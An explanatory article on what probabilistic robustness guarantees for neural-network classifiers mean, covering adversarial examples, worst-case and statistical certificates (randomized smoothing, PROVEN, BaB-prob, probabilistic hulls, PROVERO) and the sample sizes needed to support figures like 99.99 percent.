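# What a high-probability robustness guarantee for a neural network means

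## What is a robustness certificate, and where does probability enter it?

A robustness certificate is a proved statement that a classifier's prediction stays the same for a stated set of changes to an input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" and "speed limit" for photographs taken from a car. The classifiers here are neural networks, which compute a score for each class and predict the class with the highest score. Many certificates come with a figure such as 99.9 or 99.99 percent. The figure's meaning varies because authors treat different things as random when they compute it.

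Certificates exist because of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for changes to an image that raise a network's error and found that a hardly perceptible change could cause a misclassification. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick method that finds whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the error, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction. In their best-known example, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit image, changed the network's answer.

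Their explanation is that tiny changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving each value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by εmn, and n can easily exceed a hundred thousand. More recently, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used small changes of this kind to mislead commercial models that read both images and text, and they call the problem "still largely unsolved".

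### Norm balls

Calling a change to an input "small" requires a way to measure it. A digital image is a long list of numbers, and a perturbation is the list of differences between the altered image and the original. The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest difference. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A norm ball of radius ε contains every input within distance ε of the original under the chosen norm. For an image of two pixels, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square.

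With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets an attacker move every value by two brightness steps. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 leaves room to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Shifting all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by two steps produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length about 3, which is inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 but well outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.0. What a certificate guarantees therefore depends on its norm and radius.

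### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Engineers can train a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network that reads handwritten digits, and its error rate on digits altered by their attack fell from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent. That result measures robustness to only one attack. Even when an attack fails, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the failure shows only that this particular attack found no adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in certificates, describes a recurring pattern in which a new defence stops the known attacks but is later weakened by stronger or just better-tuned ones.

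A classifier f is robust at input x with radius ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. This is a worst-case guarantee because it covers every such x′, so a certificate also rules out attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within distance ε. A method's certified radius at x is the distance within which it has proved that the prediction doesn't change.

The definition does not require the prediction to be correct, as Brau and colleagues note explicitly. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake throughout the ball. Papers therefore tend to report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct and a certificate exists at the stated radius.

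### Proof without probability

Deterministic verification proves robustness without any randomness. For the photograph of a stop sign and a ball around it, the margin over each rival class is the "stop sign" score minus the rival's score. If the lowest margin anywhere in the ball is above zero for every rival, no input in the ball changes the prediction. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), sets the problem up this way. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete for common networks, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the networks grow. Practical programs instead compute a number that provably lies below the minimum, for example by carrying linear bounds through the network layer by layer. The proof is complete if this number is positive for every rival. If it is negative for some rival, either there is a real adversarial example or the bound is loose, and the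 program can split the problem into smaller cases and bound each of them again.

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it certifies every true one. When a complete method refuses to certify, an adversarial example must exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as the absence of missed violations and completeness as the absence of false alarms. Anyone relying on a certificate needs soundness first, because a sound but incomplete method errs only by refusing to certify some networks that are robust.

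Current results still show the drawbacks of requiring full proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six networks trained to be easy to certify. The better of the two for small colour images (ten classes, ℓ∞ radius 2/255) has an accuracy of 83.54 percent on unaltered images and a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent. At radius 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design are 57.19 and 35.49 percent. The competition's winning program, with 1,000 seconds for each image, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks across the six networks. The competition does include a network with 138 million parameters, though some of its tasks alter only a single pixel. Programs can also have bugs even when their methods are sound on paper. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect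 result or failed to back up a claimed counterexample.

### What "99.99 percent robust" might mean

A deterministic certificate needs no percentage, so if a supplier describes a network's prediction for the stop-sign photograph as "99.99 percent robust" at some radius, something in the supplier's calculation must have been random. There are at least four possible sources of that randomness.

The randomness may be in the perturbation. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) assumes that noise from a known distribution disturbs the image and computes a lower bound on the probability that the prediction stays the same. This probability is the classifier's probabilistic robustness, and one minus it is the violation rate. The paper's wording can suggest a stronger guarantee, since it discusses the possibility that a model "will never be fooled" and its abstract refers to "any constrained" perturbation,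 but the theorem bounds a probability over random noise. At 99.99 percent, up to one noise draw in 10,000 may still cause the stop sign to be misclassified, and an attacker doesn't have to draw at random.

The supplier may instead have used random samples to certify the network. Randomized smoothing does this by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the majority label. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α over the samples, no perturbation within any radius their procedure returns changes the smoothed prediction. They set α to 0.001; a supplier quoting 99.99 percent would have set it to 0.0001. The statement about the stop sign is a worst-case claim about every perturbation, and it is either true or false. The percentage describes how reliably the procedure avoids issuing false certificates. Li and colleagues define probabilistic verification similarly,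 requiring that the method, with probability at least 1 − α, refuse to certify an input that isn't robust.

The probability could instead come from drawing inputs at random. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that an input drawn from the data is both correctly classified and robust at radius ε. A figure of 99.99 percent would then describe a population of photographs, and this stop sign could be in the remaining 0.01 percent. The figure would also be remarkably high for ordinary image recognition, given the 66 percent above.

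The remaining candidate is the network itself. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights (the numbers it learns in training) instead of one fixed set. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound the probability that a network drawn from this distribution gives a safe output at every point of the ball. If the draw produces such a network, even an attacker who then sees its weights cannot find a point in the ball where the output is unsafe. Confusingly, they call this quantity "probabilistic robustness" too.

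| What is random | What "99.99 percent" then means for the stop sign | Does it cover an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation | At least 99.99 percent of noise draws leave the prediction unchanged | No; an attacker can choose from the other 0.01 percent |
| The certifier's samples | No perturbation in the ball changes the prediction, by a procedure that errs with probability at most 0.01 percent | Yes, inside the ball, unless the certificate is false |
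| The inputs | 99.99 percent of such photographs are correctly classified and robust; this one may not be | Only on the photographs that are robust |
| The network's weights | A randomly drawn network is robust throughout the ball with probability 99.99 percent | Yes, if the draw gives a robust network |

These can occur together. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) estimate a probability over random weights by drawing a finite number of networks, so their result also needs a margin of error and a confidence level. Wicker and colleagues need neither, because they bound whole regions of weights at once. Someone who tests the stop sign with random noise also relies on sampling, and so ends up with two percentages, a share of perturbations and a confidence in the estimate of that share. A supplier's claim is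 incomplete unless it includes both.

Most classifiers rescale their scores to add up to 100 percent, and people commonly call the largest one the network's "confidence". This percentage has nothing to do with a robustness certificate or its probability. The stop sign might well get 99.99 percent, but the network calculates that figure from that input alone, without considering neighbouring ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered handwritten digits, their network misclassified 89.4 percent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

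A high score is evidence of robustness only alongside a known limit on how fast the scores can change. Brau and colleagues give the exact relation for the ℓ2 norm. If moving the input by a distance d can never move the list of scores by more than L·d, then a lead of M over the runner-up certifies a radius of M/(√2·L). A lead of 3 certifies a radius of about 2.1 if L is 1, and about 0.002 if L is 1,000.

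### From counts to a guaranteed lower bound

With random samples, a tester has to infer a probability from a count. Suppose the tester adds fresh random noise to the stop-sign photograph n times and records each time whether the prediction stays the same. Each test is a Bernoulli trial, an experiment with two outcomes and a fixed success probability p. The tester doesn't know p and sees only the number of successes, k. The observed share k/n is a reasonable estimate of p, but it will often be too high, so a guarantee can't rely on it.

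The tester needs a lower confidence bound, which is a number computed from k and n that lies at or below the true p in at least a share 1 − α of repeated runs. The share 1 − α is the confidence level, and α is the failure probability. The bound is one-sided because only an overestimate of p leads to a false claim of robustness. A two-sided interval would use part of α to guard needlessly against underestimates. The confidence level describes the procedure over many runs, and interpreting it for any one certificate takes more care.

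The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. For any candidate value of p, one can calculate the chance of getting k or more successes in n trials. This chance grows with p. The bound is the value of p at which it equals α (or zero, if there were no successes):

P(k or more successes in n trials, given p) = α

For every smaller p, a result this good would have probability below α. The confidence level holds because, whatever the true p is, the bound exceeds it only when k is so high that the chance of k or more successes under the true p is below α. These high counts form the upper tail of the distribution, and their total probability is below α, so the bound exceeds the true p with probability below α. This argument uses no approximation and works for every n and p. It does assume that the trials are independent with the same p and that their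 number is fixed in advance. The guarantee no longer holds if a tester stops as soon as the count looks good.

Robust networks often produce an extreme case, in which all n trials succeed. The familiar textbook interval, based on the bell curve, breaks down here. It shrinks to zero width and puts p at exactly 1, as if a finite test had proved certainty. The Clopper-Pearson bound stays sensible, and it takes a very simple form. With k = n, "k or more successes" just means success every time, which has probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = α gives

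lower bound = α^(1/n)

For 10,000 trials without a failure and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993, so 10,000 successes don't support a claim of 99.99 percent at this confidence level. A single failure among the 10,000 would lower the bound to about 0.9991.

The formula also gives the "rule of three", which medical researchers use when a trial shows no side effects. If n samples show no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is 1 − α^(1/n), which for large n is about −ln(α)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the rate of bad reactions is below 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500, with 95 percent confidence. At 99.9 percent confidence, α is 0.001 and the limit is about 6.9/n.

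Cohen and colleagues use 100,000 noisy copies of each image and α = 0.001. Even if the network assigns every copy to the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 99.993 percent, and the confidence in the bound is 99.9 percent. The certificate's radius is calculated from the 99.993 percent, which describes the network's behaviour under noise. The 99.9 percent accounts for the chance that an unrepresentative sample made the bound too high.

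## How was a 99.99 percent certificate first computed?

Weng and colleagues get the 99.99 percent in PROVEN from a formula, without classifying any noisy images. They start from an existing worst-case proof and calculate a limit on how often noise from a known distribution can change the prediction. A revised version of their 2018 preprint, with more experiments, appeared in 2019 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

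In their conference abstract, Weng and colleagues call this "a first look" at such certificates, which is fair if it refers to random noise on the input. Some months earlier, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) had derived certificates that hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Those certificates cover worst-case perturbations. The only randomness comes from an estimate that replaces a computationally demanding exact calculation, so the probability is a confidence level.

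### A straight line below the margin

PROVEN works with the margin g(x) of an input x over one rival class. The goal is a lower bound on the probability that g(X) > 0 for a randomly perturbed image X. This probability is hard to calculate directly because g has many kinks. Each hidden neuron in a typical network computes a weighted sum y of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a ReLU, which can add a kink to g because it keeps y if y is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise.

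Fast-Lin, a method from Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, gets around the kinks by enclosing g between two linear functions. For every neuron, it first computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u on y while the image stays within the ball of radius ε. If l is at least zero, the ReLU has no effect anywhere in the ball. If u is at most zero, the neuron outputs zero throughout. Only the undecided neurons, with l below zero and u above it, need an approximation. For these, Fast-Lin encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

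u/(u − l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the lines are y/2 and (y + 1)/2. Fast-Lin then works back from the output to the image, using for each undecided neuron whichever line makes the margin smaller. The result is a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball:

g(x) ≥ A·x + d

Here A is a list with one weight per pixel, and d is a constant. CROWN, a successor to Fast-Lin, lets the lower line have a different slope from the upper one, which often gives a closer fit.

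Let μ be the value of this lower bound at the original image. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can reduce the bound by at most ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The worst-case certificate therefore holds if μ > ε‖A‖₁. Verifiers still use this closed form, and *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) gives it for every ℓp norm.

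### From the line to a probability

PROVEN's main theorem is a short step from here. Whenever the linear bound is above zero, the margin is above zero too, because it is at least as large. So the margin must be positive at least as often as the bound is:

P(g(X) > 0) ≥ P(A·X + d > 0)

The right-hand side involves only a weighted sum of pixel values. With few inputs, one can compute its distribution exactly. For images, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities strays from its average. Suppose the noise on each pixel is independent of the noise on the others, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε. Then, if μ is positive,

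P(g(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²))

where ‖A‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights. If μ is zero or negative, the method guarantees nothing. The inequality remains a common reference point: *SimCert* (2026), a method for certifying that a compressed network behaves like the original, uses it as a baseline.

For a probability of 99.99 percent, the formula requires μ ≥ 4.29·ε‖A‖₂, because √(2 ln 10,000) is about 4.29. PROVEN thus replaces the worst-case term ‖A‖₁ with 4.29‖A‖₂, which is usually much smaller for an image.

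To find the largest ε that passes, the program picks a value, computes the linear bound for a ball of that size, checks the condition, and then raises or lowers ε. It repeats these steps, halving the range each time. Fast-Lin and CROWN already run this kind of search for the worst-case radius, so PROVEN adds very little computing time.

The 99.99 percent in this calculation is a share of noise draws, not a statistical confidence level. Once the noise distribution is given, the bound is a mathematical fact about the network. Weng and colleagues obscure this in the preprint when they describe the resulting radius as "almost 100% guaranteed to be certified".

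### An example with 784 equal weights

The formula works best for a purely linear classifier, because the linear bound is then the margin itself. Suppose such a classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 greyscale image, and the margin on the original image is 1.568.

In the worst case, every pixel moves in the harmful direction. The margin falls by 784 × 0.1 × ε = 78.4ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.02. Under independent noise, most of the movements cancel out. The Euclidean length of the weights is √784 × 0.1 = 2.8, so the 99.99 percent condition is 1.568 ≥ 4.29 × 2.8 × ε, which gives a radius of about 0.13, or 6.5 times the worst-case radius.

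This larger ball certainly contains an adversarial example, because moving every pixel by 0.021 in the harmful direction is enough to change the prediction. The certificate is still correct because independent noise almost never moves every pixel that way. This doesn't establish whether the certificate is useful against an attacker.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative radius even here, because it has to hold for every noise distribution that meets its conditions. If the noise is uniform between −ε and ε, a bell-curve approximation puts the true 99.99 percent radius at about 13 times the worst-case radius. If each pixel moves by exactly ε up or down at random, the factor is about 7.5.

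The gain depends on how evenly the weights are spread. For n equal weights, the formula multiplies the worst-case radius by √n/4.29. With fewer than 19 inputs, this factor is below one, so the worst-case certificate is better. The worst-case certificate is also better for a large image if a few pixels carry nearly all the weight.

### The gains on real networks

Weng and colleagues tested PROVEN on MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels), CIFAR (small colour images, 3,072 values) and TinyImageNet (somewhat larger photographs). They scaled pixel values to a range of width 1. In the table below, "7×[1024]" means seven layers with 1,024 neurons each, and CNN-Cert adapts the linear bounds to convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The radii are averages over 10 images for fully connected networks and 100 for convolutional ones.

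| Network and source of linear bounds | Worst-case radius | Radius at 99.99 percent | Radius at 5 percent | Gain at 99.99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear example, 784 equal weights | 0.020 | 0.13 | 1.75 | 552% |
| MNIST 2×[20], Fast-Lin | 0.02722 | 0.04394 | 0.04897 | 61.4% |
| MNIST 2×[20], CROWN | 0.02746 | 0.04912 | 0.05307 | 78.9% |
| MNIST 3×[1024], Fast-Lin | 0.02082 | 0.02253 | 0.02318 | 8.2% |
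| MNIST 3×[1024], CROWN | 0.02397 | 0.03524 | 0.03601 | 47.1% |
| CIFAR 7×[1024], Fast-Lin | 0.00189 | 0.00192 | 0.00193 | 1.6% |
| CIFAR 7×[1024], CROWN | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 10.6% |
| MNIST 2-layer convolutional, arctan, CNN-Cert | 0.03747 | 0.13114 | 0.23028 | 250% |
| TinyImageNet 7-layer convolutional, CNN-Cert | 0.07245 | 0.07367 | 0.07370 | 1.7% |

The preprint's best result is the 78.9 percent for the tiny MNIST network. The ICML version reports gains as multiples, with headline figures of 1.8 for networks bounded by CROWN and 3.5 for CNN-Cert. The 3.5 comes from a two-layer network that uses the smooth arctan function instead of ReLUs. On TinyImageNet, the multiple rounds to 1.0.

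These gains are all far below the factor of 6.5 in the linear example. For CIFAR, with 3,072 inputs, equal weights would allow a factor of almost 13, but the seven-layer network gained only 1.6 to 10.6 percent. Uneven weights may explain part of the shortfall, but the 5 percent column suggests a bigger cause.

For a 5 percent guarantee, the condition on μ is μ ≥ 0.32·ε‖A‖₂, about 13 times weaker than at 99.99 percent. In the linear example, the radius grows in proportion, from 0.13 to 1.75. For the small MNIST network with CROWN, it grows by only 8 percent, from 0.04912 to 0.05307.

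The reason is that μ depends on ε. In a linear classifier μ is fixed, but in a network it is a lower bound that the program recomputes for each ball size. A larger ball widens the range between l and u for each neuron and leaves more neurons undecided. It also widens the gap between the two enclosing lines, which is 0.5 for l = −1 and u = 1, and 1 for l = −2 and u = 2. These errors add up through the layers, and at some radius μ reaches zero, even though the true margin at the original image hasn't changed. Beyond that radius the formula guarantees nothing at any percentage. The radii for 99.99 and 5 percent both lie just below this limit.

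The 5 percent radius therefore mainly shows where the linear bound becomes too loose to be useful. It doesn't mean that the network misclassifies 95 percent of noisy images at that distance. Weng and colleagues suggest that gains are smaller in deeper networks for a similar reason, because the linear bounds are looser and the variance is larger.

A better worst-case method can increase the certified radius more than accepting a risk does. For the 3×[1024] MNIST network, CROWN's worst-case radius of 0.02397 is larger than the radius PROVEN gets from Fast-Lin at 99.99 percent, or even at 5 percent. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) also suggests that much larger radii than Fast-Lin's can often be certified. It compared Fast-Lin with a slower worst-case method, which ran for up to 60 seconds per image, on a different set of networks. On a typical image, Fast-Lin's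 radius was between 4 and 69 percent of the slower method's, depending on the network. Even at 69 percent, the slower method certifies a radius about 45 percent larger with no risk.

### Does the 99.99 percent hold up?

The theorem requires every noise draw to land inside the ball for which the program computed the linear function, because the function lies below the margin only there. Bounded noise does so by definition, but Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, can land outside the ball because its size has no upper limit.

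Weng and colleagues treat Gaussian noise separately and require its standard deviation to be at most ε/3, reasoning that 99.7 percent of the noise then lies in the ball. This "three-sigma rule" is correct for one pixel, but the chance that 784 independent pixels all stay within ε is 0.9973^784, or about 12 percent. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, it is about 0.025 percent. The argument doesn't cover draws outside the ball. Even if 99.7 percent of whole images did stay inside, the other 0.3 percent would be 30 times the 0.01 percent that the certificate allows.

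Reducing the noise's standard deviation to about ε/5.4 would fix this. All 784 pixels would then stay within ε in 99.995 percent of draws, which leaves half of the allowed 0.01 percent chance of failure for cases where the linear bound doesn't hold.

In both versions of the paper, the result that uses Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded noise (noise with a fixed maximum size). For Gaussian noise, the ICML version keeps the three-sigma rule, and its formula is only approximate. The gains of 1.8 and 3.5 come from the bounded case, so this approximation does not affect them. The largest gains come from the Gaussian case. The conference slides of Weng and colleagues report gains of up to 5.4 for standard networks and 7 for networks trained to resist attacks, but the argument as given does not prove these at 99.99 percent.

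Both versions also contain a puzzling sentence about the experiments, which describes the bounded noise as lying within the *worst-case* radius. The worst-case certificate already covers all such noise, so the probability would be 100 percent and PROVEN would be unnecessary. The results make sense only if the noise range grows with the ε being tested, as the formula requires.

The guarantee also weakens as the number of classes grows, because the theorem bounds the margin over only one rival class at a time. A ten-class network has nine rivals. If each can outscore the predicted class in up to 0.01 percent of noise draws, at least one of them could do so in up to 0.09 percent, which lowers the guarantee for the whole prediction to 99.91 percent. With the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, it could drop to about 98 percent. Worst-case certificates don't have this problem, because if each bound always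 holds, they all hold together.

Correcting for this shrinks the radius only a little, however. To guarantee 99.99 percent against all nine rivals, one can require a failure probability of 0.01/9 percent for each, which raises the factor from 4.29 to 4.78. In the linear example, the multiple falls from 6.5 to 5.9. On real networks, where the radius barely depends on the percentage, it would shrink even less. A supplier who quotes such a figure should say whether it covers one rival or all of them.

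### Noise that moves pixels together

The certificate depends most on the assumption of independence, which makes the movements cancel. Weng and colleagues name data quantization (rounding), preprocessing and environmental background noise as sources of random perturbations. Rounding errors may be close to independent from pixel to pixel, but a passing cloud or a change of exposure shifts the whole image at once.

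In the linear example, suppose one random number, uniform between −ε and ε, shifts all 784 pixels together. When ε is 0.13, the "99.99 percent" radius, the prediction changes whenever the shift exceeds 0.02 in the harmful direction. This happens in about 42 percent of draws, compared with the certified limit of 0.01 percent.

The ICML version includes a remark that the result extends to correlated noise if the weighted sum is symmetric. But symmetry can't be enough for the same formula to hold, since the formula fails for the brightness shift, which is symmetric. A version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows any dependence would have to use ‖A‖₁ in place of ‖A‖₂, and at 99.99 percent its radius would be less than a quarter of the worst-case one. The paper lists tighter bounds for correlated bounded noise as future work. Gaussian noise is easier because a known covariance matrix, which records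 how the pixels vary together, gives the exact spread of the weighted sum, though the problem of draws outside the ball remains.

### Splitting the network: BaB-prob

PROVEN's main practical weakness is that it uses one linear bound for the whole ball. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) addresses this with branch and bound, which deterministic verifiers already use to divide a problem into cases. The program picks an undecided neuron and considers two cases, one where the neuron's input y is negative and one where it is not. Within each case the ReLU is exactly linear, so the neuron no longer contributes any error.

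For each case, the program recomputes the linear bounds and finds lower and upper limits on the probability that the case occurs with a positive margin. The cases never overlap, so their probabilities add to the overall probability. If the requirement is 95 percent and the first calculation places the probability between 90 and 99 percent, the program cannot yet decide. After a split, the two cases might contribute 60 to 61 percent and 36 to 38 percent. The total is then between 96 and 99 percent, and the program can certify the network. If the range for the total still includes the required probability, the program makes another split, choosing the case with the widest gap between its limits.

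A network has finitely many neurons, so this process must end. When no undecided neurons are left, the lower and upper limits are equal. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, given exact probabilities for the cases. PROVEN is sound under its assumptions but incomplete.

The difference is large in practice. On 30 tiny networks, 24 appeared to meet the requirement based on sampling. PROVEN certified 4 of these, while BaB-prob certified all 24 and correctly rejected the other 6. On trained MNIST networks with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, PROVEN succeeded for 23 percent of images in 0.02 seconds each, and the better version of BaB-prob settled all of them in about 6 seconds. With ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and a two-minute limit, PROVEN succeeded for 7 percent and BaB-prob for 57 percent. On the hardest CIFAR network, the rates were 3 percent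 for PROVEN and 33 percent for BaB-prob.

These experiments require a noise probability of only 95 percent and test one randomly chosen rival class per image. The probability of a case involves several conditions at once, and calculating it exactly is slow for high-dimensional noise, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate each one from 100,000 random samples. They report a confidence above 99.99 percent (1 − 10⁻⁴) for more than 99.5 percent of the problems that the program settled. Here, 99.99 percent is the confidence in a result rather than the required noise probability. A typical positive result means, with 99.99 percent confidence, that at least 95 percent of noise draws keep the chosen rival from winning.

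The confidence calculation isn't fully rigorous. Its formula requires the true probabilities of the cases, but the program uses estimates. This makes little difference at a threshold of 95 percent, but it would matter at 99.99 percent. A network whose true probability is just below 99.99 percent has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing all 100,000 samples. With a single case and an estimate of 100 percent, the formula would put that chance at about 1 in 3 million. The program also keeps splitting and checking until the confidence is high enough. Each check is another chance of a lucky sample, and the formula doesn't account for the repetition.

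Sampling can also be used to compute the linear bounds themselves. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) does this to obtain tighter bounds, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

### Splitting the input: probabilistic hulls

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids a confidence level by dividing up the input space instead of the network. Its "hulls" are boxes of inputs. For Gaussian noise, a standard formula gives the exact probability that the input falls in a given box, and CROWN checks whether the network behaves safely throughout the box. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The gap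 between the bounds is the total probability of the boxes that CROWN can't settle, and the program divides the most probable of these further.

The hard part is choosing large boxes that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The program runs the network on random inputs, keeps mostly those near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree divides the space by cutting along one input at a time, and the resulting regions are the new boxes. The random samples only affect where the program cuts, so an unlucky sample makes the program slower or the interval wider but can't make the result false.

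Gaussian noise has an unlimited range, so the program starts from a box that contains more than 99.999 percent of the probability and counts whatever lies outside as neither safe nor unsafe. This makes the lower bound slightly lower, but it remains valid.

The main test used ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance with five inputs each. For one network, the program took 47 seconds to bound the probability of safe behaviour between 98.47 and 100 percent. ProbStar, an earlier tool, took 316 seconds and gave a range of 93.37 to 99.72 percent. The program's intervals were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide across the nine networks tested, and 8 to 65 points wide on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. These intervals are too wide to establish a figure like 99.99 percent, which would need a lower bound within 0.01 points of 100 percent.

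The number of inputs largely determines which kind of splitting works. Wang and Tsiotras found that an older program that splits the input space settled 92 percent of ACAS Xu problems, while BaB-prob settled 48 percent. On their MNIST networks, the older program never settled more than 40 percent. The hull method has the same limitation in the worst case, according to its paper. Cutting each of an image's 784 pixel ranges once would produce 2^784 boxes.

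## Can random testing alone establish such a figure?

Random testing alone can establish the figure if it concerns random perturbations. The tester counts violations among random draws and doesn't need to see the network's weights. The number of tests doesn't depend on the number of pixels in the image or the size of the network. The result always includes both an upper bound θ on the violation rate and a confidence level 1 − δ for that bound. Here δ is the procedure's failure probability, written α in the Clopper-Pearson bound.

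### 92,099 tests without a failure

Suppose a buyer of the stop-sign classifier wants a violation rate of at most 0.01 percent, with 99.99 percent confidence. The simplest plan is to fix a number of tests n in advance and accept the network only if it passes all of them. The α^(1/n) formula, with δ as α and 1 − θ as the lower bound, then gives the number of tests:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − θ)

With θ and δ both at 0.0001, n is 92,099. The table gives the count for other combinations.

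| Violation rate θ | 99 percent confidence | 99.99 percent confidence | 99.9999 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 459 | 917 | 1,375 |
| 0.1 percent | 4,603 | 9,206 | 13,809 |
| 0.01 percent | 46,050 | 92,099 | 138,149 |
| 0.001 percent | 460,515 | 921,030 | 1,381,545 |

For small θ, the number of clean tests needed is close to ln(1/δ)/θ. Making θ ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests, because violations that are ten times rarer take ten times as long to find. Making δ ten times smaller takes far fewer extra tests. At θ = 0.01 percent, each additional run of about 23,000 clean tests divides the chance of accepting a bad network by ten.

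The plan often rejects good networks. A network with a violation rate of 0.001 percent, a tenth of what the buyer asked for, passes all 92,099 tests only about 40 percent of the time. To pass with 90 percent probability, it would need a rate of about one in 874,000. The tester can't simply rerun the whole set after a failure, because each new attempt gives a bad network another chance to pass.

### PROVERO: controlling both errors

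Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, limit both kinds of error. Their program, PROVERO, takes a network, a distribution of inputs, a threshold θ, a tolerance η and a failure probability δ. It returns "Yes" or "No" under two conditions:

- If the violation rate is at most θ, it returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If the violation rate is above θ + η, it returns "No" with probability at least 1 − δ.

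Either answer is acceptable when the violation rate is between θ and θ + η, so a "Yes" rules out only rates above θ + η. This matters a lot when η is large. In one main experiment, θ is 0.01 percent and η is 0.1 percent, so a "Yes" establishes with 99 percent confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.11 percent. In another, θ and η are both 1 percent, and the paper reports "less than" 1 percent adversarial examples, but its conditions support only an upper bound of 2 percent.

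The obvious way to meet both conditions is to estimate the violation rate to within η/2. A Chernoff bound, which limits how often an observed share differs greatly from the true one, gives a sufficient sample size of 12·ln(1/δ)/η². For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is over 55 million. The number is so large mainly because η is squared. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a tolerance ten times finer takes a hundred times as many samples. Baluta and colleagues calculate that testing this many samples would take more than 1,083 GPU-hours for a network that needs 70.9 milliseconds per image.

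The formula also requires more tests than necessary. θ doesn't appear in it, so a network that fails 30 percent of the time needs as many tests as one that fails 10.05 percent of the time. The constant 12 is larger than it needs to be, and a bell-curve approximation gives a requirement of about 2 million tests in this example.

PROVERO saves samples by trying cheap tests first. Each test takes two values, θ₁ and θ₂, and uses one batch of samples to distinguish a rate of at most θ₁ from a rate above θ₂. The wider the gap between them, the smaller the batch. The program proceeds as follows:

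1. It tests the interval from 0 to θ and returns "Yes" if the observed rate is low enough.
2. It tests the interval from θ + η to 1 and returns "No" if the observed rate is high enough.
3. If neither test settles the matter, it halves both intervals, keeping the ends nearest the threshold, and tries again.
4. Once the intervals are no wider than η, it runs a final test of θ against θ + η.

PROVERO divides δ by the largest number of tests it could need, so the total failure probability stays below δ. In the 55-million example, the first test takes about 150 samples and the last about 7.5 million. If the true rate is 30 percent, PROVERO returns "No" after 4,246 samples.

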